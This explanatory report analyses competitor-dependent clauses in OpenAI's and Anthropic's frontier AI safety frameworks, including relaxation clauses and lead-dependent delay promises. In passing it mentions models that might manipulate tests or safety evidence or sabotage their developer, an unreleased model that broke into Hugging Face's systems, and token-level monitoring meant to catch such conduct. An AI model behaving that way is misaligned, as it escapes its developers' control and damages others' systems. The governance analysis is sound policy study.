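# Clauses in frontier AI safety frameworks that depend on what competitors do

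## Safety frameworks, and why a competitor's conduct enters them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company states which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and which protective measures it will apply once a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers of "frontier" models, the most capable of their time, publish such frameworks under various names. Most of the promises in them concern only the developer, which commits to test its model, protect it, and hold it back if the protections are not good enough. Some promises also depend on other companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its requirements after a competitor releases a dangerous system with weaker protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay only in stated competitive situations. A competitor-conditional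 clause is wording that makes a developer's obligation depend on what other developers do.

### The if-then commitment

The basic unit of a safety framework is the if-then commitment. One of the people who helped develop the idea in 2023 described its form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to implement them.

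The primer's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The developer first names the ability that worries it, which the primer calls a tripwire and most frameworks call a capability threshold. In this example, the ability is advising a malicious person, in conversation, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer then names the safeguards. It will deploy such a model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined user who tried to extract the advice, and it will store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. The developer needs both safeguards because users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get a model to break its own rules, and anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop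 refusing. If the developer cannot yet provide these safeguards, it does not deploy the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

Nobody can run the ideal test of whether a model has reached the threshold, which would be to recruit people with no relevant expertise, give them money, equipment and the model, ask them to build and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Developers instead use easier tests, such as whether the model can answer questions in biology and chemistry as well as a person can. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be able to stand in for an expert adviser, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous, so a prudent developer leaves a buffer and acts when the tests suggest that the threshold is near. It is hard for a developer to judge even its own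 model this way, and one that relies on a competitor-conditional clause must also judge a competitor's model.

Safety frameworks appeal partly because people can agree on them while disagreeing about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive. People who expect such models soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who expect them late or never are committing to little more than a testing programme.

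The published frameworks follow the pattern unevenly. METR, the non-profit research group that introduced the concept, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. OpenAI uses two levels of threshold, High and Critical. At High, safeguards must be ready before deployment. At Critical, OpenAI also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

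In its pure form, an if-then commitment is unilateral, meaning it holds whatever other developers do. A company bound by the weapons example would have to withhold its unprotected model even if a competitor had been selling a model with the same ability for months.

### Voluntary texts that their authors can amend

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to produce their own frameworks by a 2025 summit in France. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, by METR's count.

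The companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and as a living document. Between September 2023 and July 2026 it issued nine versions, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a company oversight body. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed, but it doesn't need consent from anyone outside the company. Some amendments follow a failure to meet the policy's terms. In its public log of updates, Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it completed a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. The next version of the policy set the interval at six months, to avoid rushed testing, the company said. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that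 it expected to update its framework again before it had any model at the Critical level.

Safety frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passages that METR reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, though the developer still describes its own approach to thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI address their legal duties partly in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act, while the company still uses its Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The clauses this report covers are in the voluntary documents.

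Before any framework had a detailed clause about competitors, developers could already respond to competitors' conduct by amending their frameworks. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone at Anthropic as a personal view, points out that earlier versions had always said Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not hold to similar ones. A detailed clause is narrower than the power to amend, which a developer can use for any reason. In a detailed clause, the developer states beforehand which conduct by competitors would matter and what it would then do.

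### Absolute and marginal risk

Understanding competitor-conditional clauses requires distinguishing a model's absolute risk from its marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk the model poses, regardless of what other systems exist. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to what other available systems already pose.

Suppose one company has released a model that can coach a novice through making a nerve agent, and its filters do not work. A second company finishes an equally able model and has to decide whether to spend three months on filters of its own. Without them, the absolute risk of release is high, because anyone who asks will get help. The marginal risk may be small, because the same person could already get that help from the first company's model. If the first company then withdraws its model, the second model's marginal risk jumps, even though the model itself has not changed.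 While both models are available, each company can truthfully report that its own adds little risk given the other, even though a novice can still get help making a nerve agent.

Anthropic says it previously committed to mitigations that would bring the absolute risk of its models down to acceptable levels, regardless of what other developers did. Since February 2026 it has instead published periodic Risk Reports, in which it analyses the absolute risk that remains after safeguards but may also argue from marginal risk. It defines such an argument as one that its systems' risks are relatively lower in view of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A competitor's risk is unavoidable only if neither regulation nor persuasion nor a change of mind by the competitor will reduce it, and a developer that wants to release a model has an interest in believing that this is the case. Anthropic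 does commit to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is limited.

OpenAI also makes this comparison in its routine decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, judges whether a release has sufficient safeguards, the evidence it considers includes the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. It does this before any use of the passage that allows OpenAI to lower its requirements.

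### The collective-action problem

Developers say they look at competitors' safeguards as well as their own because of a collective-action problem, a situation in which each party does what is sensible for itself and all of them end up worse off. A cautious company spends its own money and time on caution. In November 2026, for example, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. No rule required its competitors to wait too. Such a delay lowers the chance of catastrophe for everyone, including companies that did not slow down, but the total risk depends on what all of them do.

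Anthropic takes the argument further in its policy. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. This argument needs more support than the basic claim that pausing puts a company at a disadvantage, which is clearly true. Whether a pause also makes the world more dangerous depends on how much good the company would have done by staying at the frontier, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

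The argument also applies more to some dangers than to others. Somebody who wants advice on weapons will go to the least protected model that can give it, so one developer's filters achieve little once a comparable but less protected model is available to everyone. But each AI system that could sabotage the company running it is a separate source of danger, so a developer that makes its own system safe removes one of them, whatever its competitors do. A competitor's carelessness is therefore a better excuse for weaker misuse filters than for weaker control over a developer's own models.

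The usual remedy for a collective-action problem is a rule that binds everyone. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls the race to the bottom under commercial competition "very real" and proposes legislation, alongside steps that Anthropic takes voluntarily and alone. Developers write competitor-conditional clauses in the absence of a rule that covers the whole field.

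### The forms a clause can take

Developers can let competitors' conduct into a framework in several ways:

- Under a relaxation clause, the developer may lower its safeguards after a competitor has acted with weaker ones.
- Under a lead-dependent commitment, the developer promises to delay, but only for as long as it believes that it is significantly ahead.
- Under a matching commitment, the developer promises to be at least as careful as its competitors if there is good evidence that they are careful.
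- A developer can recommend safeguards to the whole field and make its own adoption of them depend on whether the others adopt them.
- A developer can measure its capability thresholds against what is already available, so that a model counts as dangerous only if it gives people something they could not get elsewhere.

A company could adopt both a relaxation clause and a matching commitment without contradiction, because the first applies when its competitors are careless and the second when they are careful.

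Comparative thresholds are the easiest to overlook because they look like technical definitions. Whether competitors' releases affect them depends largely on the baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers help beyond what a novice could get from the tools available in 2021. Since that date is fixed, competitors' later releases do not move the threshold. Meta, in the passage that METR reproduces, defines its thresholds by the extent to which frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and that passage contains no date. If Meta's assessors counted competitors' current models among the existing ways to bring about the scenario, every dangerous release elsewhere would make it harder for a new Meta model to reach the threshold. Meta's safeguards could then weaken without the company deciding to weaken them or having any change to announce.

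Anyone drafting or assessing a competitor-conditional clause has to ask what triggers it, which might be a competitor's release, the mere development of a system, or a belief about who is ahead. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, the developer itself judges whether the trigger has occurred, though it sees its competitors' safeguards mostly from outside. Clauses can also differ in how far they let safeguards fall, and in whether the limit is the competitor's level or some level of risk. The developer may have to announce the change and show its evidence, or it may be free to act without doing either. Finally, a clause may or may not have an end. Anthropic's promise to delay while ahead lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI's passage on lowering its requirements names no date or event that ends the adjustment. It does require the company to keep its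 safeguards more protective than the competitor's, so OpenAI would have to raise them again if the competitor's caught up.

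## Clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards after a competitor's release

OpenAI's relaxation clause is a short passage on marginal risk in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. It covers the possibility that another developer will build or release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Such a system could raise the overall risk of severe harm and reduce how much OpenAI's own safeguards lower that risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer's system has had this effect, it could adjust the safeguards it requires, on certain conditions.

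OpenAI summarised the clause the same day in a blog post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The summary differs from the framework in several places, and some of the differences change what would count as a trigger or how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards.

### What triggers OpenAI's clause

The competitor can be any other developer of frontier models. OpenAI does not define the term, and it does not require the competitor to be large, commercial or leading the field. A single competitor is enough to trigger the clause, and a small company that publishes the weights of a very capable model could do so as easily as Google.

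OpenAI's framework refers to a competitor that might "develop or release" the system, while the blog post mentions only a release. The two therefore differ on systems that a competitor develops but doesn't release. The public cannot ask an unreleased model for help with a weapon, so it adds little to the risk of misuse unless somebody steals it, but it could still escape its developer's control. OpenAI would also find it much harder to learn what an unreleased system can do. Because the framework is the policy and the post only summarizes it, it is safer to assume that OpenAI has kept the option of responding to unreleased systems too.

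The competitor's system must have High or Critical capability in one of the three areas that OpenAI tracks most closely: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. The blog post refers only to "a high-risk system". A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while one with Critical capability creates a new kind of route to such harm. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

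OpenAI wrote these thresholds for its own models, and one of them is hard to apply to other developers' models. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. To apply this threshold to a competitor's unreleased model, OpenAI would have to estimate how much its own researchers would gain from a model they cannot use.

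The competitor must also lack safeguards "comparable" to the ones OpenAI has committed to, whatever the law or the rest of the industry requires. For security, OpenAI's commitments include a list of required practices, such as multi-factor authentication, strictly limited access to models and independent audits. For misuse, OpenAI commits to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It gives examples, including training a model to refuse, monitoring its use and verifying customers' identities, but doesn't require any particular measure. A competitor that skips identity checks might still have comparable protection if its other measures work well enough, though this is difficult to judge from outside.

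OpenAI sets no standard of evidence for "rigorously confirm" and names no outside party that must agree. Even so, the phrase sets a higher bar than OpenAI uses for its own models. In its separate Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. OpenAI has thus added safeguards when in doubt about its own models, and doubt about a competitor's model should not lead it to lower its requirements.

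The two texts also differ on what OpenAI has to confirm. The framework requires it to confirm that the scenario has occurred, meaning that a competitor has built or released such a system without comparable safeguards. The blog post requires it to confirm that "the risk landscape has actually changed", which is more demanding. A competitor might release an unprotected model and withdraw it a day later, or release one when several equally dangerous and unprotected models are already on sale. Either event would fit the scenario without changing the risk landscape much.

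### What OpenAI could then do

Once OpenAI has confirmed the trigger, it "could adjust accordingly" the level of safeguards it requires in that capability area. The blog post's wording is that it "may adjust" its requirements. Neither wording requires it to adjust anything. OpenAI avoids the word "lower", but its promise to stay more protective than the competitor would have no purpose if it were raising its safeguards.

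The framework lets OpenAI lower only its safeguards, and only in the same risk area as the competitor's model. A competitor's poorly safeguarded biology model, for example, would not let OpenAI weaken its protections against cyberattack. The blog post does not limit the permission to one area, and it refers to "our requirements", which could also include testing and reporting.

Within an area, though, the permission covers filters against misuse, security of the weights, and measures against a model that acts against its developer's wishes, without distinguishing between them. A competitor's carelessness is a weaker reason to relax the last of these than the other two. For self-improvement, the only safeguard that OpenAI lists at the High level is a set of security controls. Relaxing them would weaken protection against theft and tampering, and the argument that this adds little risk would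 hold only if a thief could already get an equally useful model elsewhere.

OpenAI also leaves open whether the competitor's system has to be as capable as its own. The clause applies when a competitor releases a system at High or Critical, and it then allows OpenAI to relax safeguards across the whole capability area. Read literally, it could let OpenAI relax its safeguards for a model at Critical after a competitor's release at High. The word "accordingly" and the condition on overall risk both count against that reading.

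At the Critical level, the framework's guideline in all three areas is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text therefore contains no Critical standard for OpenAI to lower. A more serious gap is that OpenAI does not explain whether a competitor's conduct could justify adjusting the halt.

Suppose that a competitor sells access to a model with High cyber capability, does not check who its customers are and does not monitor what they do. For its own model at that level, OpenAI requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model widely inside the company. Having confirmed the facts, OpenAI might stop verifying some customers' identities while it continued to monitor their requests and block dangerous ones. It would still be more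 careful than the competitor. It could make this change only on these conditions:

- OpenAI must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards at a level more protective than the other developer's.
- It must share information to validate the claim that they are more protective.

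The framework joins the last two in a single condition, which OpenAI says is meant to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. The blog post leaves out the promise to share information. OpenAI makes all these judgements itself through its usual process for safety decisions, in which the chief executive or a delegate has the final say within management. The framework gives OpenAI this sort of discretion throughout, and Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion about it in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

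### A way around the conditions

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can also compare a model with competitors' models without using the clause, as part of its routine review of whether the model's safeguards are sufficient. For this comparison, the group only has to review other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and "any public evidence" of their safeguards. It does not have to confirm anything rigorously or meet the clause's other conditions.

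In principle, the clause changes what OpenAI requires, while the routine review helps the group decide whether a model meets the existing requirement. But the existing requirement is only that safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk, so the group might accept weaker safeguards if it believes that a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere. OpenAI would then have lowered its protection in practice without adjusting its requirements, and would have no adjustment to announce.

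An outsider who waits for a public acknowledgement could therefore miss the change. The material OpenAI publishes with each major release would be better evidence. For models beyond the High threshold, OpenAI has promised to include information about the safeguards and its reasoning for deployment, though it may summarise or redact this to protect safety or intellectual property.

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

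In the framework's change log, OpenAI lists its approach to marginal risk as a change from the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It describes the new passage as a way of "maintaining responsible safeguards" and encouraging good practice across the industry if another developer releases a dangerous system. OpenAI does not say in the change log that the passage permits weaker safeguards.

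On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The reasons concerned its own models rather than a competitor's release. Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, then a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wrote that day in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that these events had made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent.

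OpenAI announced stricter measures than before. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new monitoring system that samples every token, the small unit of text that a model processes. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20 per cent to the computing required. OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. OpenAI had already been using the system since 7 August whenever Astra used tools.

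Stricter commitments could make the relaxation clause easier to trigger. The clause compares competitors with what OpenAI has promised, so each promise OpenAI adds gives competitors another way to fall short. If OpenAI wrote the new monitoring into the framework, a company unwilling to take on similar monitoring might no longer have comparable safeguards. OpenAI would still have to meet the other conditions before it relaxed anything, but a competitor could trigger the clause without being unusually careless.

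OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had a model at the Critical level, but it did not do so in time. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model, for cybersecurity. For the definition of Critical, *Path to Astra* linked to the company's announcement of the April 2025 framework.

Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its practices for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risk of a system. That framework may be the promised rewrite, a part of it or a separate document. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model moved from one stage of development to the next. It does not appear to have published a new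 version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 clause is the latest known wording, and it is unclear whether OpenAI will keep it.

OpenAI has meanwhile argued for an arrangement that would reduce the need for such a clause. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI argues that developers could then continue without penalizing the more cautious among them. Altman and Brockman did not settle how to enforce the limits. If some developers could ignore the common standard, OpenAI would have the same reason for a relaxation clause as before.

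### Anthropic's two earlier versions

Anthropic had provisions of this type before OpenAI did, and has since replaced them. Its first policy, from September 2023, included one for an extreme emergency in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling up its AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless somebody stopped it. Anthropic could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions if AI would help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with government authorities, and would make the case publicly as far as possible.

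This exception was much narrower than OpenAI's. An ordinary competitor with poor filters would not have triggered it, nor would a dangerous release that a more powerful Anthropic model could not help counter. The justification also differed, because Anthropic would have accepted more risk from its own models to counter a greater danger, whereas a company that argues from marginal risk claims that its model adds little to an existing danger. The 2023 text did not set a minimum level for Anthropic's safeguards, which is perhaps understandable in a provision for imminent catastrophe.

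When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it moved the subject to a footnote, which it kept through the 2025 versions. The new wording was far closer to what OpenAI would adopt six months later. The footnote applied if another frontier developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without measures equivalent to those Anthropic required, so that the other developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small, and said it might lower its required safeguards. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

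Anthropic's footnote could apply sooner than OpenAI's clause, because a competitor only had to be on track to pass a threshold. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not promise to confirm the facts rigorously or to remain more careful than the competitor, so on paper it could have lowered its safeguards to the competitor's level or below. Anthropic did commit to seeking regulation, which had some value because it meant working against the situation that excused its lower safeguards. OpenAI made no such commitment, so it can keep the lower safeguards for as long as the conditions hold without trying to change the competitor's behaviour.

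The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 replaced the footnote. The company may now appeal to marginal risk in its Risk Reports, so it no longer needs special permission to lower a fixed set of required safeguards.

### Frameworks without a relaxation clause

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, has no clause that lets it lower its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. Under the framework, if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough protection. It may take other companies' deployed models into account when it analyses the risk.

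The omission could restrain OpenAI's use of the clause in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) called that framework "the foundation" of its approach when it published the legal document in May. The legal document also covers smaller disasters, including the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI might therefore conclude that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm but would make an attack with a hundred victims unacceptably likely. This restraint is limited, because OpenAI also decides what level of risk is acceptable under the legal document.

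Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold helps determine whether a model counts as dangerous, so it is not a relaxation clause either. A relaxation clause applies after a model has crossed a threshold and lets the developer do less than it had promised.

| Policy | Trigger | Permission | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 (latest known version) | Another frontier developer develops or releases a system at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI rigorously confirms it | OpenAI "could adjust" its required safeguards in that capability area | No meaningful increase in overall risk; public acknowledgement; safeguards more protective than the competitor's; information to validate this |
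| Anthropic, September 2023 (replaced) | A clearly bad actor scales so recklessly that global catastrophe is likely and imminent, and AI would help in the defence | Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially | Consultation with government; public case as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to early 2026 (replaced) | Another frontier developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards | Acknowledgement of the overall risk, including its own; significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate |

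## Clauses that tie restraint to a lead or to competitors' safeguards

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy combined a general promise with an exception, the footnote about competitors with weaker safeguards. In version 2.2 (May 2025), Anthropic described the promise as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI, the company had committed from the first version onwards to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped both the promise and the exception in version 3.0. It now promises to delay only in two situations, defined by how close its competitors are and how careful they are.

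### What Anthropic plans alone and what it recommends to everyone

The rewritten policy is built around a table of four dangers. For each, Anthropic describes a capability threshold, the measures it plans to take itself, and the measures it recommends to the whole industry. It expects to achieve its own plans regardless of what other companies do. It believes the recommendations would keep catastrophic risk low if every frontier developer followed them, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

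For two of the dangers, Anthropic's plan is close to its recommendation. One is a model that helps people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that has access to sensitive systems, most likely inside an AI company, and could sabotage them in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommendation in both cases but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers adapt and models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

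It states no such expectation for models that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons. For these, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even skilled and well-resourced groups are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or steal it. That would probably mean security at roughly SL4 on a scale devised by RAND, a research institute. Anthropic itself plans to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat, and to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models. Those protections include conversation filters, access controls and payments to people who find jailbreaks.

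The gap is widest for models that automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument for each of these claims:

- Nobody who uses the model or steals its weights, including a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- The model does not significantly help malicious insiders to cause one either, even if the insider is a highly privileged engineer or the chief executive.
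- The developer has not trained dangerous goals into the model, on purpose or by accident, or the model is for some other reason unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on its own.

By this stage, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind such arguments, so Anthropic also wants developers to examine whether a model could have manipulated the evidence.

Anthropic's own plans for the same threshold are mostly activities. It will carry out ambitious research projects on security, keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, and systematically assess its models' alignment. It will also build an internal team that is better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them, and publish Risk Reports on all this work, with external review. Even if Anthropic did all of this, it might still be unable to argue that its model is safe from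 theft by a foreign intelligence service.

Some of these plans are also less firm than a commitment. Many come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals that Anthropic grades itself against and describes as "not hard commitments." Anthropic may revise the goals, though it says it will try not to make one less ambitious just because it can't be reached. By April 2026, it had launched the security research projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones, but starting a project is much easier than securing a model. The jailbreak goal was more demanding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed it in October 2026, about three months early, after comparing an automated system with its paid outside testers. That test covered only Anthropic's filters against biological weapons.

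The recommendations also depend on what competitors do. Anthropic would base the required level of security on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies in such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. Each developer could therefore need less security as more of its rivals joined, although it would still have to defend against everyone outside the regime.

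### The commitments in Appendix A

Anthropic puts its clauses that depend on competitors in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which covers three situations. It describes these commitments as "necessarily high-level and limited" and says it will often lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

| Situation | Evidence required | Promise | Delay | When it ends |
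|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, in development and deployment, as needed | When Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until Anthropic has caught up | No end stated, but the condition fails if one of those competitors can no longer make the argument |
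| One competitor has a better measure | Strong evidence that the measure is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor, or about the same | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily | No end stated |

The policy's most demanding promise applies when Anthropic has a clear lead. The "strong argument" that Anthropic would then require follows its recommendations to the industry, so in this case it comes close to the standard that it otherwise declines to adopt alone. This fits the collective-action problem, because a company that is far ahead can stop for a while without letting a less careful competitor set the pace.

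Anthropic's promise can lapse more easily than it can begin to apply. It applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence about what other companies will do next, much of which they keep secret. It lapses if Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant, even without clear evidence that anyone has caught up. Anthropic does not define "soon" or "significant", and Appendix A does not require it to announce that the promise has begun to apply or has lapsed.

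The size of the lead also limits the promise, because competitors advance while Anthropic works on safeguards. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, needs a year to build the strong argument, and is six months ahead of its nearest competitor. If Anthropic regards six months as "soon", the promise never applies. If it doesn't, the promise holds for less than six months, because the lead will stop being significant before it disappears. Anthropic could then continue without the argument, unless its competitors were careful enough to bring the next promise into force.

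If **competitors have strong safety measures**, Anthropic promises to match them. The condition covers only companies that have a highly capable model or will have one soon, so a careless company far behind the frontier does not affect it. The promise does not apply if even one of the covered companies is careless, or if Anthropic cannot assess the safeguards of a careful one. The condition therefore gets harder to meet as more companies reach the frontier. If four companies were there and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of satisfying Anthropic, the chance that all four would do so would be about 41 per cent.

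When the promise applies, Anthropic has to match the competitors' "overall risk reduction posture", as far as it can tell using its best efforts. It doesn't have to copy any particular safeguard, so it could offset weaker security with better monitoring if it judged the total effect to be as good. The standard depends on what the competitors have achieved, but it should also be high, since the promise applies only when they can argue convincingly that they have contained catastrophic risk.

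**One competitor has a better measure.** Anthropic calls this scenario "general upleveling". A single competitor is enough to trigger it, and it is the only one of the three scenarios that can apply to models below the highly capable level. Suppose that a rival finds a more reliable way to detect people who spread a dangerous request over many separate conversations. If Anthropic could do the same for about what it cost the rival, even if that was a lot, it would have to make a significant effort to do so. It could keep training and releasing models in the meantime, and it would have kept its promise even if that effort failed.

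### What makes a model highly capable

Both promises to delay depend on the definition of a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic has changed twice since February without changing the wording of the three scenarios. Broadly, a model is highly capable if it can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, but the exact test has been difficult to write.

In version 3.0, Anthropic described highly capable models as those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. It planned to test only for AI research at first, where a model had to be able to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year to count as highly capable.

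Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI systems improve or doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double the pace. Anthropic replied that it meant the pace. In version 3.1, dated April 2026, Anthropic wrote a new test, which a model meets if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. A model also meets the test if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

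Dramatic acceleration means double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, which multiplies the effective scale of their systems by 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, so effective scale would have to grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year, not 18.

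The version 3.1 test left open what to compare the new rate with. Anthropic compared it with the rate it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research. But progress might have slowed without AI. If effective scale would have grown only threefold in a year without AI's help, but keeps growing ninefold with it, as before, then AI has doubled the rate compared with what would have happened otherwise, because ninefold growth is two successive threefold increases. Outside observers would still see no acceleration.

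Anthropic excluded this case in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the expected rate without AI and the best sustained rate that the company observed before AI contributed significantly, measured over at least three generations of models. In the example, growth would have to reach 81-fold if ninefold was the earlier best. Version 3.4 also requires that a continuing trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could" do so.

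Anthropic made this change because it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. If AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes, there is a strong argument that the trend will continue rather than accelerate. This is a sensible way to identify an explosive change, but it narrows both promises to delay, because a company whose models already do a large share of its research may still not have a model that counts as highly capable. The change does not affect the route through replacing the whole research staff.

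The definition of a highly capable model also leaves out other dangers. As of version 3.4, Anthropic treats a model as highly capable only if it concludes that the model crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Neither promise to delay would apply to a model that could help a well-funded team develop a new pandemic agent but could not automate AI research, no matter how large Anthropic's lead was or how careful its competitors were.

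### The situation without a promise

Anthropic makes no promise to delay in a close race against at least one less careful competitor. Suppose that Anthropic and two competitors are all within a few months of having highly capable models. One competitor can make a strong case that its model is safe, while the other has weak security and little monitoring. Anthropic is not in the lead, because others will soon have such models, and it cannot say that all its competitors have strong safety measures. If one of the careful competitor's safeguards is better than Anthropic's, Anthropic may have to try to match it, but it does not have to wait until it succeeds.

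This omission is deliberate, because Anthropic argues that a responsible developer's pause in this situation could leave the world less safe. Anthropic also makes no promise when it does not know enough, for example if two competitors are close behind and one publishes nothing useful about its safeguards. Under the policy, that silence has the same effect as known carelessness, since neither provides the strong evidence that the matching commitment requires.

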